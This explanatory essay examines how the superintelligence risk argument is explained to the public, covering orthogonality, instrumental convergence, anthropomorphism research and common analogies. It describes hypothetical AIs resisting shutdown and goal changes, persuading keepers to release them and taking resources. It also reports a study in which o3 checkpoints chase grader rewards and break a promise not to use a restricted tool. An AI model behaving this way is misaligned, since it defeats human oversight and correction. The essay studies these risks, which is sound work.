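# Explaining a superintelligence's motives to the public: analogies, stories, games and their effect on concern about AI

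## The argument that the public is asked to understand

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at essentially every mental task. For more than twenty years, some philosophers and AI researchers have argued that one might destroy humanity without hating it, as a side effect of pursuing some other goal very well. Novelists, game designers, video makers and campaigners have tried to explain this argument to people with no background in the subject, and researchers have begun to measure what those audiences take away. The argument is hard to explain because people make sense of other agents by treating them as human, and a superintelligence would not be human.

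The argument itself is short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out most of it in three papers published between 2002 and 2012.

### The basic terms

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines a superintelligence as one that greatly outperforms the best human minds "in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom, and social skills". IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it could only play chess. Corporations do not qualify either, nor does the scientific community, which is not integrated enough to count as one mind (you cannot hold a conversation with it). Social skills matter because Bostrom thought that a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer, and able to communicate only through a text screen, might persuade its keepers to let it out.

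The AI that people use in late 2026 differs from the AI Bostrom described, but it is closer to it than anything that existed when he wrote. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The strongest systems hold fluent conversations, prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. So people who hear superintelligence explained now already have an AI on their phones, and they may well picture that one.

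An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's future. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Car theft is a personal risk that is endurable, meaning the victim can recover, whereas a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Even a conventional world war would not qualify, since humanity could eventually recover from it.

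A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. In an example from the 2002 paper, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a math problem. It converts the whole solar system into an enormous calculator to get the answer, killing the person who asked. This happens without any malfunction, because the machine's makers had mistakenly made a minor task its highest goal.

### From paperclips to extinction

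A year later Bostrom replaced the calculator with paperclips. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, because a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing its goals. This "paperclip maximizer" resists any attempt to change its goal and turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* traces the first mention to a mailing-list post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and people later disputed its intended lesson. Paperclips suited the example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, they stir no feelings.

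The reasoning that leads from the goal to the catastrophe runs like this:

1. Intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and fitting means to ends. A machine has more of it if it is better at getting results, whatever the results are.
2. This skill serves one end as well as another. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, supposes that aliens offer people a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip. Nobody would find the job intellectually mysterious. People would work out how to make a great many paperclips, and they would remember to harvest food and eat it along the way.
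3. A machine could do the same planning without any payment, because paperclips are its final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake. This is the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any goal.
4. Some means are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, listed staying in existence, keeping one's goal unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. Agents with very different final goals would therefore seek much the same means. This is instrumental convergence.
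5. Human beings get in the way. They might switch the machine off or rewrite its goal, and their bodies, farms and cities contain matter that could become paperclips.
6. If the machine is so powerful that nobody can stop it, it removes the threat and takes the matter. Humanity ends, and there are more paperclips.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, and Yudkowsky stresses that the possible designs include kind machines. It rules out only the idea that any machine intelligent enough to run the world would realize by itself that paperclips are pointless. The thesis has a few unusual exceptions. A mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and no mind can pursue a contradiction, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

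Some of the resistance to the thesis is about words, since philosophers often build sensible ends into their idea of a rational agent. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, invented a man who minds pain in the ordinary way except that he never cares about pain due on a future Tuesday. Parfit held that this preference would be irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, and planning is what matters to anyone trying to predict what a machine will do. (Philosophers have other objections that are not about words.)

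Most of what makes the argument frightening comes from instrumental convergence. A machine built to make paperclips may place no value on its own existence, but it has a reason to survive because it cannot make paperclips if it no longer exists. It has a similar reason to protect its goal. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi, who does not want people murdered and would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill, because he can foresee the murders. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximizer would refuse to let anyone make it care about people. Bostrom had used this logic in 2003 as reassurance that an initially friendly superintelligence can be relied on not to rid itself of its friendliness.

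It is harder to believe that a superintelligence would keep seeking resources, but even giving it a small goal might not prevent this. Bostrom considered a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it spends more resources checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, then checks again, because every check makes it slightly more certain. If using resources has no downside for the machine and there is nothing else it would rather do, it never stops checking.

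Popular retellings can easily leave out that important "if." Bostrom wrote that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these means, not that all of them must. He also thought that taking everything would be worthwhile only for a machine that could get resources very easily and had no rivals of similar strength. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how powerful the machine is, and a listener who doubts that any machine could become that powerful has a reason to reject the last step while accepting the others.

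### Why the conclusion needs no malice

In this story, the programmers meant well and the machine bears no one ill will. It computes how many paperclips each available action would produce and takes the action that produces the most. Yudkowsky points out that when the machine takes a person apart for atoms, it has not judged that person to be worthless, because it never computed the person's worth.

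Stephen Omohundro, who wrote two pioneering papers on the same idea, had called these common tendencies "basic AI drives". Bostrom objected that the word "drive" suggests an inner tug like hunger or ambition. People fill out their tax returns because failing to would cause trouble for nearly everything else they want, not because they have a drive to do it. The machine is supposed to seek its own survival, or the planet's iron, for the same kind of reason.

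A machine that gets more paperclips by cooperating with people will cooperate, perhaps for years. Bostrom expected its conduct to change as soon as it calculated that it could get more by destroying them. Relations need not worsen first, so people might have no warning. Good behaviour so far is weak evidence of safety if the machine behaved well only because that got it more paperclips.

Showing that this outcome is likely, and not just possible, requires further claims about how companies actually build AI, how reliably they can give it the goals they intend, and how quickly it could gain power. The argument also doesn't settle which policy is best. In 2003 Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible" seemed to be the way to minimise overall risk, since it could help with other dangers such as weapons made with nanotechnology. Many people who now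 spread his example want governments to stop anyone from building it.

### Who has tried to reach the public

For years the argument circulated mainly among researchers and on a few online forums. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought it to general readers in 2014. Elon Musk promoted the book, and Vice's *Simulated Universe Thinker Nick Bostrom Hasn't Stopped Believing* described Bostrom as riding "a new wave of notoriety".

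In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured scientists in the field, signed it with the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers wanted to make such worries easier to voice. The statement doesn't explain why an AI would cause extinction, so readers have to trust the signatories on that point.

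In 2025, by contrast, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a whole book of reasons, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". This claim is far stronger than Bostrom's theses, and not every reader thought the book justified it. Kraus (2025) gave his verdict in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, and a disappointed reader complained in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book never argues its thesis. The middle of the book is a fictional scenario, and 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) introduced a video that retells it for people new to the arguments. Aric, who made the video, reported feeling more worried after reading the book.

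By the spring of 2026 this had become an organised, funded effort. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for established video makers, who had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Creators like these can reach far more people than campaigners do themselves, as the British campaign group ControlAI found. Its own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 together, while one paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. Jeffrey Ladish, who left the AI company Anthropic and founded the research group Palisade, warned the fellows against using the field's vocabulary, saying, "No one will understand you." The newspaper also reported that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity.

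The argument that reached the largest audience came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) put the post at over 115 million views. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his argument that the companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure they are under, and that each keeps going because it expects a competitor to move faster if it stops. This is an insider's testimony about companies, and very little of it concerns what a machine would want or why.

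Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, argues that Coxon's post spread more widely than earlier ones because of its timing. Jan Leike's nearly identical message on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about a million in two days. By the time Coxon posted, Lichtenberg says, the American public had turned against data centres, partly over electricity bills, and was receptive to criticism of the companies that build them. He adds that a belief can keep spreading because people encounter it repeatedly, whether or not it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience does not make the warning more credible than Sharma's.

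### Understanding, likelihood and salience

View counts are also a poor measure of success because they don't measure any of the changes communicators want. Communicators may want people to understand the argument well enough to explain why a machine with no ill will might kill everyone. They may want people to judge the catastrophe more likely, or to rank the issue higher among the problems they care about, which is called salience. Worry is a separate effect, since a person can be badly frightened by an outcome they think is unlikely.

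Understanding the argument and believing its conclusion don't always go together. Hank Green, a popular science presenter on YouTube, made a paid post with ControlAI and interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He has presumably understood the argument, but he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Others might believe the conclusion without understanding the argument. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Someone who trusts Hubinger might adopt that figure without knowing how AI could kill everyone.

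Support for a policy is no better a sign of understanding. In the autumn of 2026, YouTube creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them backed a call for a global slowdown of AI, and some gave their reasons on the campaign's page, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*. One cited AI models that had escaped a test environment and hacked a real company, which bears on Bostrom's argument. Two others gave reasons that have little to do with that argument: one signed to protect the environment and the other to fight misinformation.

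The early signs about salience are conflicting. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, had found by April 2026 that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships. Five months later, in the week after Coxon's post, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #81* that AI risk had soared in public salience. They were using "salience" more loosely, to describe a surge of attention, and a person can follow a story for a week without ranking it higher among their own concerns.

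## Why people find a non-human agent hard to imagine

To follow the paperclip argument, a listener has to picture an agent that plans better than any person but has no human feelings. Older psychological research on how people attribute minds to things suggests that many listeners will either imagine the agent with human feelings without noticing, or decide that something without feelings can't have goals.

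### How people recognise a mind

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked one group of 34 to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The rest described living things, mostly people (two saw birds), and many supplied a plot in which the large triangle bullied the other two shapes. Presumably none of them believed that the shapes had motives, but movement that looked purposeful was enough to prompt these descriptions.

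Anthropomorphism is attributing human thoughts, feelings or motives to something that is not human. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three factors make it stronger or weaker. The first is knowledge. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they start from that and correct it if they know better and can spare the effort. The other two are people's wish to predict and control what goes on around them and their wish for company. A lonely person should therefore anthropomorphise more, and so should someone facing a thing that is important and hard to predict. On this theory, people should anthropomorphise a superintelligence more than almost anything else, because its behaviour would matter enormously and nobody has met one, so nobody knows enough to correct the first guess.

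Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, also in 2007, studied what people think a mind consists of. About 2,400 people compared pairs drawn from thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, a robot and God. They judged, for instance, whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee was more able to feel pain. Two dimensions, "experience" (including hunger, fear, pain and joy) and "agency" (including planning, memory and self-control), accounted for nearly all the variation across eighteen mental capacities. People saw God as having a great deal of agency and little experience, and the robot as having some agency and almost no experience.

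So people can imagine a powerful planner with few feelings. But two details of the result could make the risk harder to explain. Desire fell under experience, along with hunger and pain, so a listener who accepts that a machine feels nothing may conclude that it wants nothing either. Morality fell under agency, along with planning, so a listener who accepts that the machine plans superbly may expect it to know right from wrong and act on it. These are guesses about how the pattern would carry over to superintelligence, which the study did not cover.

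### What it does and what it is like

The philosopher Thomas Nagel asked in 1974 what it is like to be a bat. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day and catching insects by mouth at dusk, but Nagel pointed out that this shows only what it would be like for *that person* to behave as a bat does. He wanted to know what it is like for the bat, which finds its prey by echolocation, and he thought humans could not imagine that.

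A biologist can predict that a bat will close on a moth and turn when the moth turns, without knowing what the bat experiences. The argument about superintelligence likewise depends only on predicting behavior, such as acquiring resources and resisting shutdown. It works equally well whether or not the machine has an inner life, so the objection that the machine won't be conscious doesn't answer it.

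People usually work out what someone will probably do by asking how they would feel in that person's position. Biologists can instead learn how bats behave by watching them, but nobody can watch a superintelligence. People can only reason from what it is trying to achieve, and few have had any practice at doing that without also imagining how it feels.

### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, traced the difficulty back to evolution. He began with some arithmetic about sexual reproduction. Suppose that an ability depends on ten genes working together and that half the population carries each gene. Only one individual in 1,024 will then have all ten. Natural selection can hardly build anything complicated out of parts that so rarely meet, so complicated machinery has to be nearly universal in a species. One robin may have smoother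 feathers than another, but both have wings. Human minds should likewise share the same basic machinery, and Yudkowsky cited evidence that people in every known culture feel joy, disgust, anger and fear and show them with the same facial expressions. (Psychologists have since disputed how uniform the expressions are. His argument can survive some variation.)

His next premise is that every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another human being. Since their rivals had much the same brain as they did, our ancestors could predict them with little effort by imagining what they themselves would do in the same situation.

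People also fail to notice traits that all humans share. An anthropologist wouldn't be excited to find that a newly discovered tribe eats food and tells stories. In the same way, someone who expects a slighted machine to be angry doesn't notice that this is an assumption about how the machine works, because it seems obvious.

It follows that people should anthropomorphise unconsciously, even against their stated beliefs, and Yudkowsky drew on an experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil (1996) to support this. Participants said firmly that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. But when they retold stories about God, they tended to put God in one place, finishing one job before starting the next. Another group heard the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors and effectors covering every square centimetre of the Earth. They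 humanised Uncomp too, though significantly less than the first group had humanised God. This is the closest the chapter comes to direct evidence, but the experiment concerns location and attention, so it doesn't show that people also imagine a computer having human motives, such as a grudge.

The last premise is that the borrowed predictions are unjustified. Yudkowsky argued that on a map of all possible minds, humans would fill a tiny circle in one corner, and "AI" would be a name for nearly everything else. Bostrom makes the same point by comparing the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the slapstick comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different only because we measure them on a human scale, and you might be unable to tell their brains apart if you saw them side by side. Bostrom thinks an AI could be stranger than an alien, because an alien would presumably have evolved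 and might care about food, injury and its offspring.

Yudkowsky's favourite example comes from the covers of old science fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The illustrator thought the woman was attractive in herself, whoever was looking, and so assumed the monster would be attracted to her. He probably never reasoned that giant insects desire women. He might reply that an insect with advanced technology would notice how nice soft skin is and re-engineer itself to prefer it. Yudkowsky says this repeats the mistake, because an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want to like anything else.

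### The hateful person and the mere machine

The theory predicts that audiences will make two opposite mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares describe both in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website. They reject both, even when the reasoning leads to conclusions they share.

One mistake is to imagine the AI as a person. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone who expects AIs to turn on humanity out of resentment at unpaid work is assuming human emotions without giving any reason to expect them. People make the same mistake when they ask why a computer would want control of the world's factories and think of dictators, who enjoy control. In the actual argument, the AI wants the factories only because they are useful. A listener who has a dictator in mind and then reflects that computers have no egos will probably reject the conclusion that an AI would seek control.

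The opposite mistake is to treat the AI as a "mere machine". In 1989, an interviewer asked Garry Kasparov whether a computer would ever be world chess champion. He called the idea ridiculous, since a machine would always remain a machine. In 1996 he played an early version of IBM's Deep Blue, and in the first game it gave up a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He had thought no computer could see far enough ahead to make it. He won the match, but wrote afterwards that the program drifted without a plan when it had nothing concrete to calculate towards. He expected to stay ahead of computers for a few more years, but lost to Deep Blue in 1997.

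The chess program Deep Blue found its moves by searching enormous numbers of positions, and passion was never part of how it worked. A rising human player who lost all ambition would get worse, and Kasparov seems to have expected a passionless machine to play like a human with something missing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Deep Blue to a robotic arm, which has no blood but does not fail the way a bloodless human arm would.

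A milder version of the same mistake is to imagine a machine that follows orders too literally, like a runaway lawnmower, and never realises that nobody wanted this. The paperclip story is easy to read this way. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that reading because an AI good enough at predicting the world would know what its operators meant. They worry that it wouldn't care. The distinction matters more now that everyday AI usually understands what people mean, because anyone who thinks the danger is misunderstanding has good reason to think it is going away.

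Both mistakes appear in *The Matrix*. Its machines fit the stereotype of being cold and logical, but they also feel an emotion, disgust, toward human emotion.

This account of how audiences go wrong is a theory, and the examples given for it so far are a film, some magazine covers and one chess champion. These examples illustrate the mistakes but don't show how common the mistakes are.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

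A listener who avoids both mistakes will probably ask exactly how the machine would do it. Communicators have no good answer, for a principled reason.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains how someone can predict an outcome without being able to predict the actions that lead to it. He plays chess too badly to tell a world champion from an ordinary grandmaster. Asked to guess either player's next move, he would name the best move he could see, so his guess would be the same for both. He can still believe that Kasparov is the better player, because he thinks Kasparov is more likely to win. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through a strange city can't predict a single turn but can predict the arrival. The passenger would make the same prediction if the friend lived across town and every turn were different.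 The prediction depends on knowing that the friend wants the passenger to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads.

You can't predict every move a stronger player will make. If you could predict all of Deep Blue's moves, you could play chess as well as it does by making them yourself. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, names this uncertainty after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who ran into it when he tried to write about a superhuman character. As an agent gets smarter, you become less sure what it will do next but more sure of the outcome.

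A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, objected that you can't predict any one toss of a fair coin but can be confident that about half of a long run of tosses will be heads, and no one thinks the coin is intelligent.

The Arbital entry answers this well with a thought experiment. Suppose you are playing chess against Deep Blue, and on every turn you assign a probability to each move it might make. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves by lottery using your probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and think you have a good chance against RandomBlue. If a coin has a one-half chance of landing heads on each toss, you can forecast about five hundred heads in a thousand tosses. You can't forecast Deep Blue's game from its move probabilities alone in this way,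 since you also know that it picks moves *because* they lead to wins. The two players also differ in what you should conclude from a move you thought unlikely. If Deep Blue makes one, it has probably found something you missed, and you should feel worse about your position. If RandomBlue makes one, the lottery has probably picked a bad move.

This makes it hard for a communicator to answer when people ask exactly how a superintelligence would cause a disaster. Any plan they describe is one a human could think of, so it is probably worse than what a superintelligence would find, and the audience will soon see ways to stop it. That refutes only the one plan, but it will feel like refuting the whole idea. Declining to describe a plan sounds like evasion. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, explains how the book handles this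 problem. Yudkowsky and Soares call the path to disaster a "hard call" and its endpoint an "easy call", just as nobody can predict how each molecule in an ice cube will move, but anyone can predict that the cube will melt in a cup of water.

However, the audience's suspicion is partly fair, because "It would find a way" can be used to defend almost any claim about a clever enough opponent. Chess players' confidence in strong programs is based on many thousands of games, played under fixed rules with equal pieces at the start. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* restates the case with Stockfish 17, a current chess program that would beat nearly everyone who reads the page. But even Stockfish would lose to a competent amateur if it started with a king and two pawns against a full set. The Arbital entry also acknowledges that in a very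 simple, closed game, people may already know the best possible play, and no amount of intelligence can improve on it. Noughts and crosses is an example.

Much therefore depends on whether a superintelligence would start with enough resources or could make its own. Yudkowsky's chapter argues that people hear "intelligence", think of a professor, and conclude that brains are no match for guns or money, forgetting that intelligence produced both. An observer of early humans would have seen no claws or armour, and no sign that they would one day build tanks. This is a good reply to people who equate intelligence with academic ability, but it doesn't settle how fast a machine could do the same. Humans took tens of thousands of years, and no other animal was monitoring their progress as people might monitor a machine's.

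### Whether the machine would be alien

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the agent would be unlike us. The map of possible minds is not enough to establish this, because AI companies do not pick minds from it at random.

Developers begin by training a language model to predict enormous quantities of human writing. Some critics say such a system has to absorb a great deal of how people think, so its motives may turn out fairly human and the instinct to anthropomorphise it may be roughly right. Bostrom himself allowed in 2012 that a digital mind copied directly from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, although copying or later enhancement could easily corrupt them. A language model is a much looser copy, made from the writing of millions of people.

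Defenders of the risk argument reply that an AI can predict people without resembling them. Yudkowsky imagines a paperclip maximizer that predicts with extreme accuracy what humans will say about morality, and uses the predictions to make paperclips. Companies also keep training their systems after the text-prediction stage, and he and Soares expect the result to be "an alien mechanical mind", a phrase from their book quoted in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. No superintelligence exists to settle the dispute, but some of the older writing now seems overconfident. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, than one with human-like values. Today's developers do not write either goal into a machine. They adjust a network until its outputs score well, then try to work out what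 they have produced.

The human-text objection is also less comforting than it sounds. People have sought power and killed for it, and a machine that learned its motives from them might be the dictator that Yudkowsky and Soares tell audiences not to imagine. A strange motive also isn't necessarily dangerous. 80,000 Hours lists the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* among the critiques of the book. An AI could care about something no human has ever cared about and still leave people alone. The argument holds only if the AI's goal conflicts with human survival, which strangeness alone doesn't guarantee.

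Some philosophers argue against the orthogonality thesis by appealing to moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anybody thinks about them. If moral realism is correct, they argue, a machine clever enough to master calculus, logic and human moral philosophy, which it might learn in order to deceive us, should discover the moral truths as well. It would then see that paperclips are not worth a single life, and stop killing people to make them. Humans have reasoned their way past many evolved instincts, so these philosophers expect that a far better reasoner could get past a fixation on paperclips.

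Yudkowsky would probably compare this objection to the magazine illustrator defending his insect. But the moral realist has a serious argument, and Bostrom offers two replies. A machine might have a desire strong enough to override whatever it learned about morality. Or it might plan superbly but lack the ability to grasp moral truths, like Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Yudkowsky adds that a machine that only counts paperclips never asks whether its goal is justified. On this view, a moral realist can accept the orthogonality thesis but must give up the claim that moral knowledge motivates every being that has it. A realist may answer that reasoning is a single ability, so a mind that thinks well about everything else would also think well about its own goals. Cleverer paperclip stories won't resolve that disagreement.

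Other critics argue that if many powerful AIs competed for the same resources, one with a fixed devotion to paperclips would be at a disadvantage, because it would have to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed. Rivals that pursued intelligence and power for their own sake wouldn't have this problem, so over time they would win. These critics say evolution has often led creatures to pursue useful means as ends in themselves, and they see no reason for that to stop with machines.

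Yudkowsky answers that a paperclip maximizer would be at no disadvantage. If we can see that doing science or gaining power is useful in the long run, so can it, and it will do science "for now" without loving science. Selection would also stop if one machine won and left no competitors. Still, goals may be less fixed than in the simple story. Bostrom listed cases in which an agent would have reason to change its own goals, for example to convince a partner that it will keep a bargain, or because part of a complicated goal takes more resources to store than it is ever likely to be worth. The outcome of this dispute matters little for the public argument, because an AI that wanted power for its own sake would look more like the villain the audience first thought of but would be no kinder to people than one that wanted paperclips.

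### A motive that training can produce

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) gives a concrete example of a motive that is neither human ambition nor a love of paperclips. It examines what happens when companies train AI by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers want the model to learn the task, but it may instead learn to produce whatever it believes the grader rewards. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking.

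This is hard to detect, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically. Nor is it enough to describe a grader's preferences in the prompt and see what happens. A capable model may recognise the test, and one chose to side with users on the grounds that graders would reward that. So the researchers changed what the models believed. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, company memos and transcripts, which described a grader that liked one thing and another authority that liked the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same tasks and measured:

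*grader gap = how often the model does X when the grader likes X and the other authority doesn't, minus how often it does X when the preferences are reversed*

The second authority was essential because, with only one, a model could look as if it cared about the law when it was trying to please somebody else. In early trials without it, a model that the team had built to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it.

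The team tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The first tests involved trivial choices, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a loop. Averaged over fourteen sets of coding tasks, the model tended to favour the grader's preference over other authorities' more strongly as training went on, while its choices between those other authorities changed little. The team then tested honesty. In one task, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the job without it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

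In a reasonable check of the method, Højmark and colleagues built models to please a known authority, and the method picked out the right one on a set of short programming tasks. The documents may have had side effects, though. Both sets reduced the early version's promise-breaking to well below its starting level, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. The results also cover only the tasks tested and unfinished versions of o3 that the public never used.

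*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, describes a stranger case. A user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

That answer involves no malice or grand plan. A paperclip maximizer has the same goal whatever anyone else thinks, whereas this model's behaviour changed with its beliefs about who was scoring it and how. The closest human comparison is a student who works only for the exam, which may also be the best comparison for a general audience. But a student has reasons for wanting the grade, as well as family, emotions and plans beyond the exam. The researchers didn't measure any of these in the model and didn't need to. Their definition leaves open whether a model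 seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping its developers from modifying it.

The study also bears on the moral realists' hope. The late version of o3 sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and broke the promise anyway, so recognising what its developers wanted was not enough to make it comply. A realist can fairly reply that o3 is not a superintelligence and that a wiser machine would do better.

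None of this shows that such a system would kill anyone. The researchers worry about what it would do once it was no longer being graded, or once it could influence the grader. They warn that in the extreme case it might try to seize control of the scoring. People chatting with a reward-seeking model would be unlikely to notice its motive, because the model is helpful as long as the grader rewards helpfulness.

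## Analogies and parables used by researchers

People who explain superintelligence to the public usually begin with a familiar analogy, such as a genie or an anthill, rather than an experiment like the one on o3. A good analogy conveys one step of the argument quickly, but listeners then fill in the other steps from what they know about the familiar thing, and many false beliefs about AI arise this way.

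The last two comparisons in the table come from *That Alien Message*, a short story Yudkowsky published in 2008, and a parable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares.

| Comparison | In the AI's place | In humanity's place | Step it conveys | False belief it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie or enchanted broom | Whatever grants the wish | The person wishing | A badly chosen goal can ruin whoever chose it | Better wording would make AI safe |
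| Anthill | Builders | Ants | Indifference can kill | People could do nothing to the AI, so it would ignore them |
| Gorillas | Humans | Gorillas | Greater ability brings control | Greater intelligence brings a wish to dominate |
| Evolution and contraception | Humans | Evolution, as the "developer" | Training instils goals imperfectly | Training is as crude as natural selection |
| *That Alien Message* | Fast-thinking humans | Slow aliens | Greater ability, especially speed | An AI would be a prisoner planning its escape |
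| The Correct-Nest aliens | Species with no interest in stones | Aliens who care about stones | Other minds need not share our goals | All possible goals are equally likely |

### Genies and enchanted brooms

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has done more than most to spread the wish stories. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and judge its intelligence by how well it achieves that objective. If they leave out something they care about, a more capable machine will do more damage, even if it never becomes conscious or invents a goal of its own. Russell says this is why people who get three wishes from a genie always spend the third on undoing the first two.

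In a public lecture at Gresham College, Warner (2023) made the same point with King Midas, who wanted to be rich and wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. He could no longer eat or drink, and his family turned to gold. A more modern example, from GreaterWrong, is an AI that aims to increase the number of smiles, as a stand-in for happiness, and could succeed by rearranging everyone's faces.

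The stories are easy to remember, but a listener can still draw an unexpected moral from them. Tomorrow's Company's *Guilty* (2021), a short post about Russell's BBC Reith Lecture, retells both Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders brooms to fetch water and forgets to set a limit. The post correctly reports that the objective matters most, but then concludes that the threat "isn't really posed by AI" and blames what companies focus on. This is only one listener, though a fairly attentive one, and the lecture seems to have made this person more worried about business than about machines.

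The natural lesson of wish stories is to choose your words carefully, since Midas could have avoided his fate by asking for money. Genie stories have a further problem, because in many of them the genie twists the wish out of spite. The enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is a better choice for communicators because it causes a flood without malice.

### Ants and gorillas

Stephen Hawking gave a well-known version of the anthill comparison in 2015, while answering questions from Reddit users. In his example, a person in charge of a hydroelectric project doesn't hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley to be flooded, the ants will drown. Soares made the same point without an analogy on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about us, "we tend to die as a side effect". In an older line, quoted in a wiki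 entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, the AI neither hates nor loves people but could use their atoms for something else.

The ant analogy conveys indifference better than anything else in the table. But builders destroy only the colonies in their way, and ants are thriving as a whole, so a listener might accept the entire comparison and expect humanity to lose some territory but survive. To show that an AI could cause extinction, the communicator still has to explain why it would want everything.

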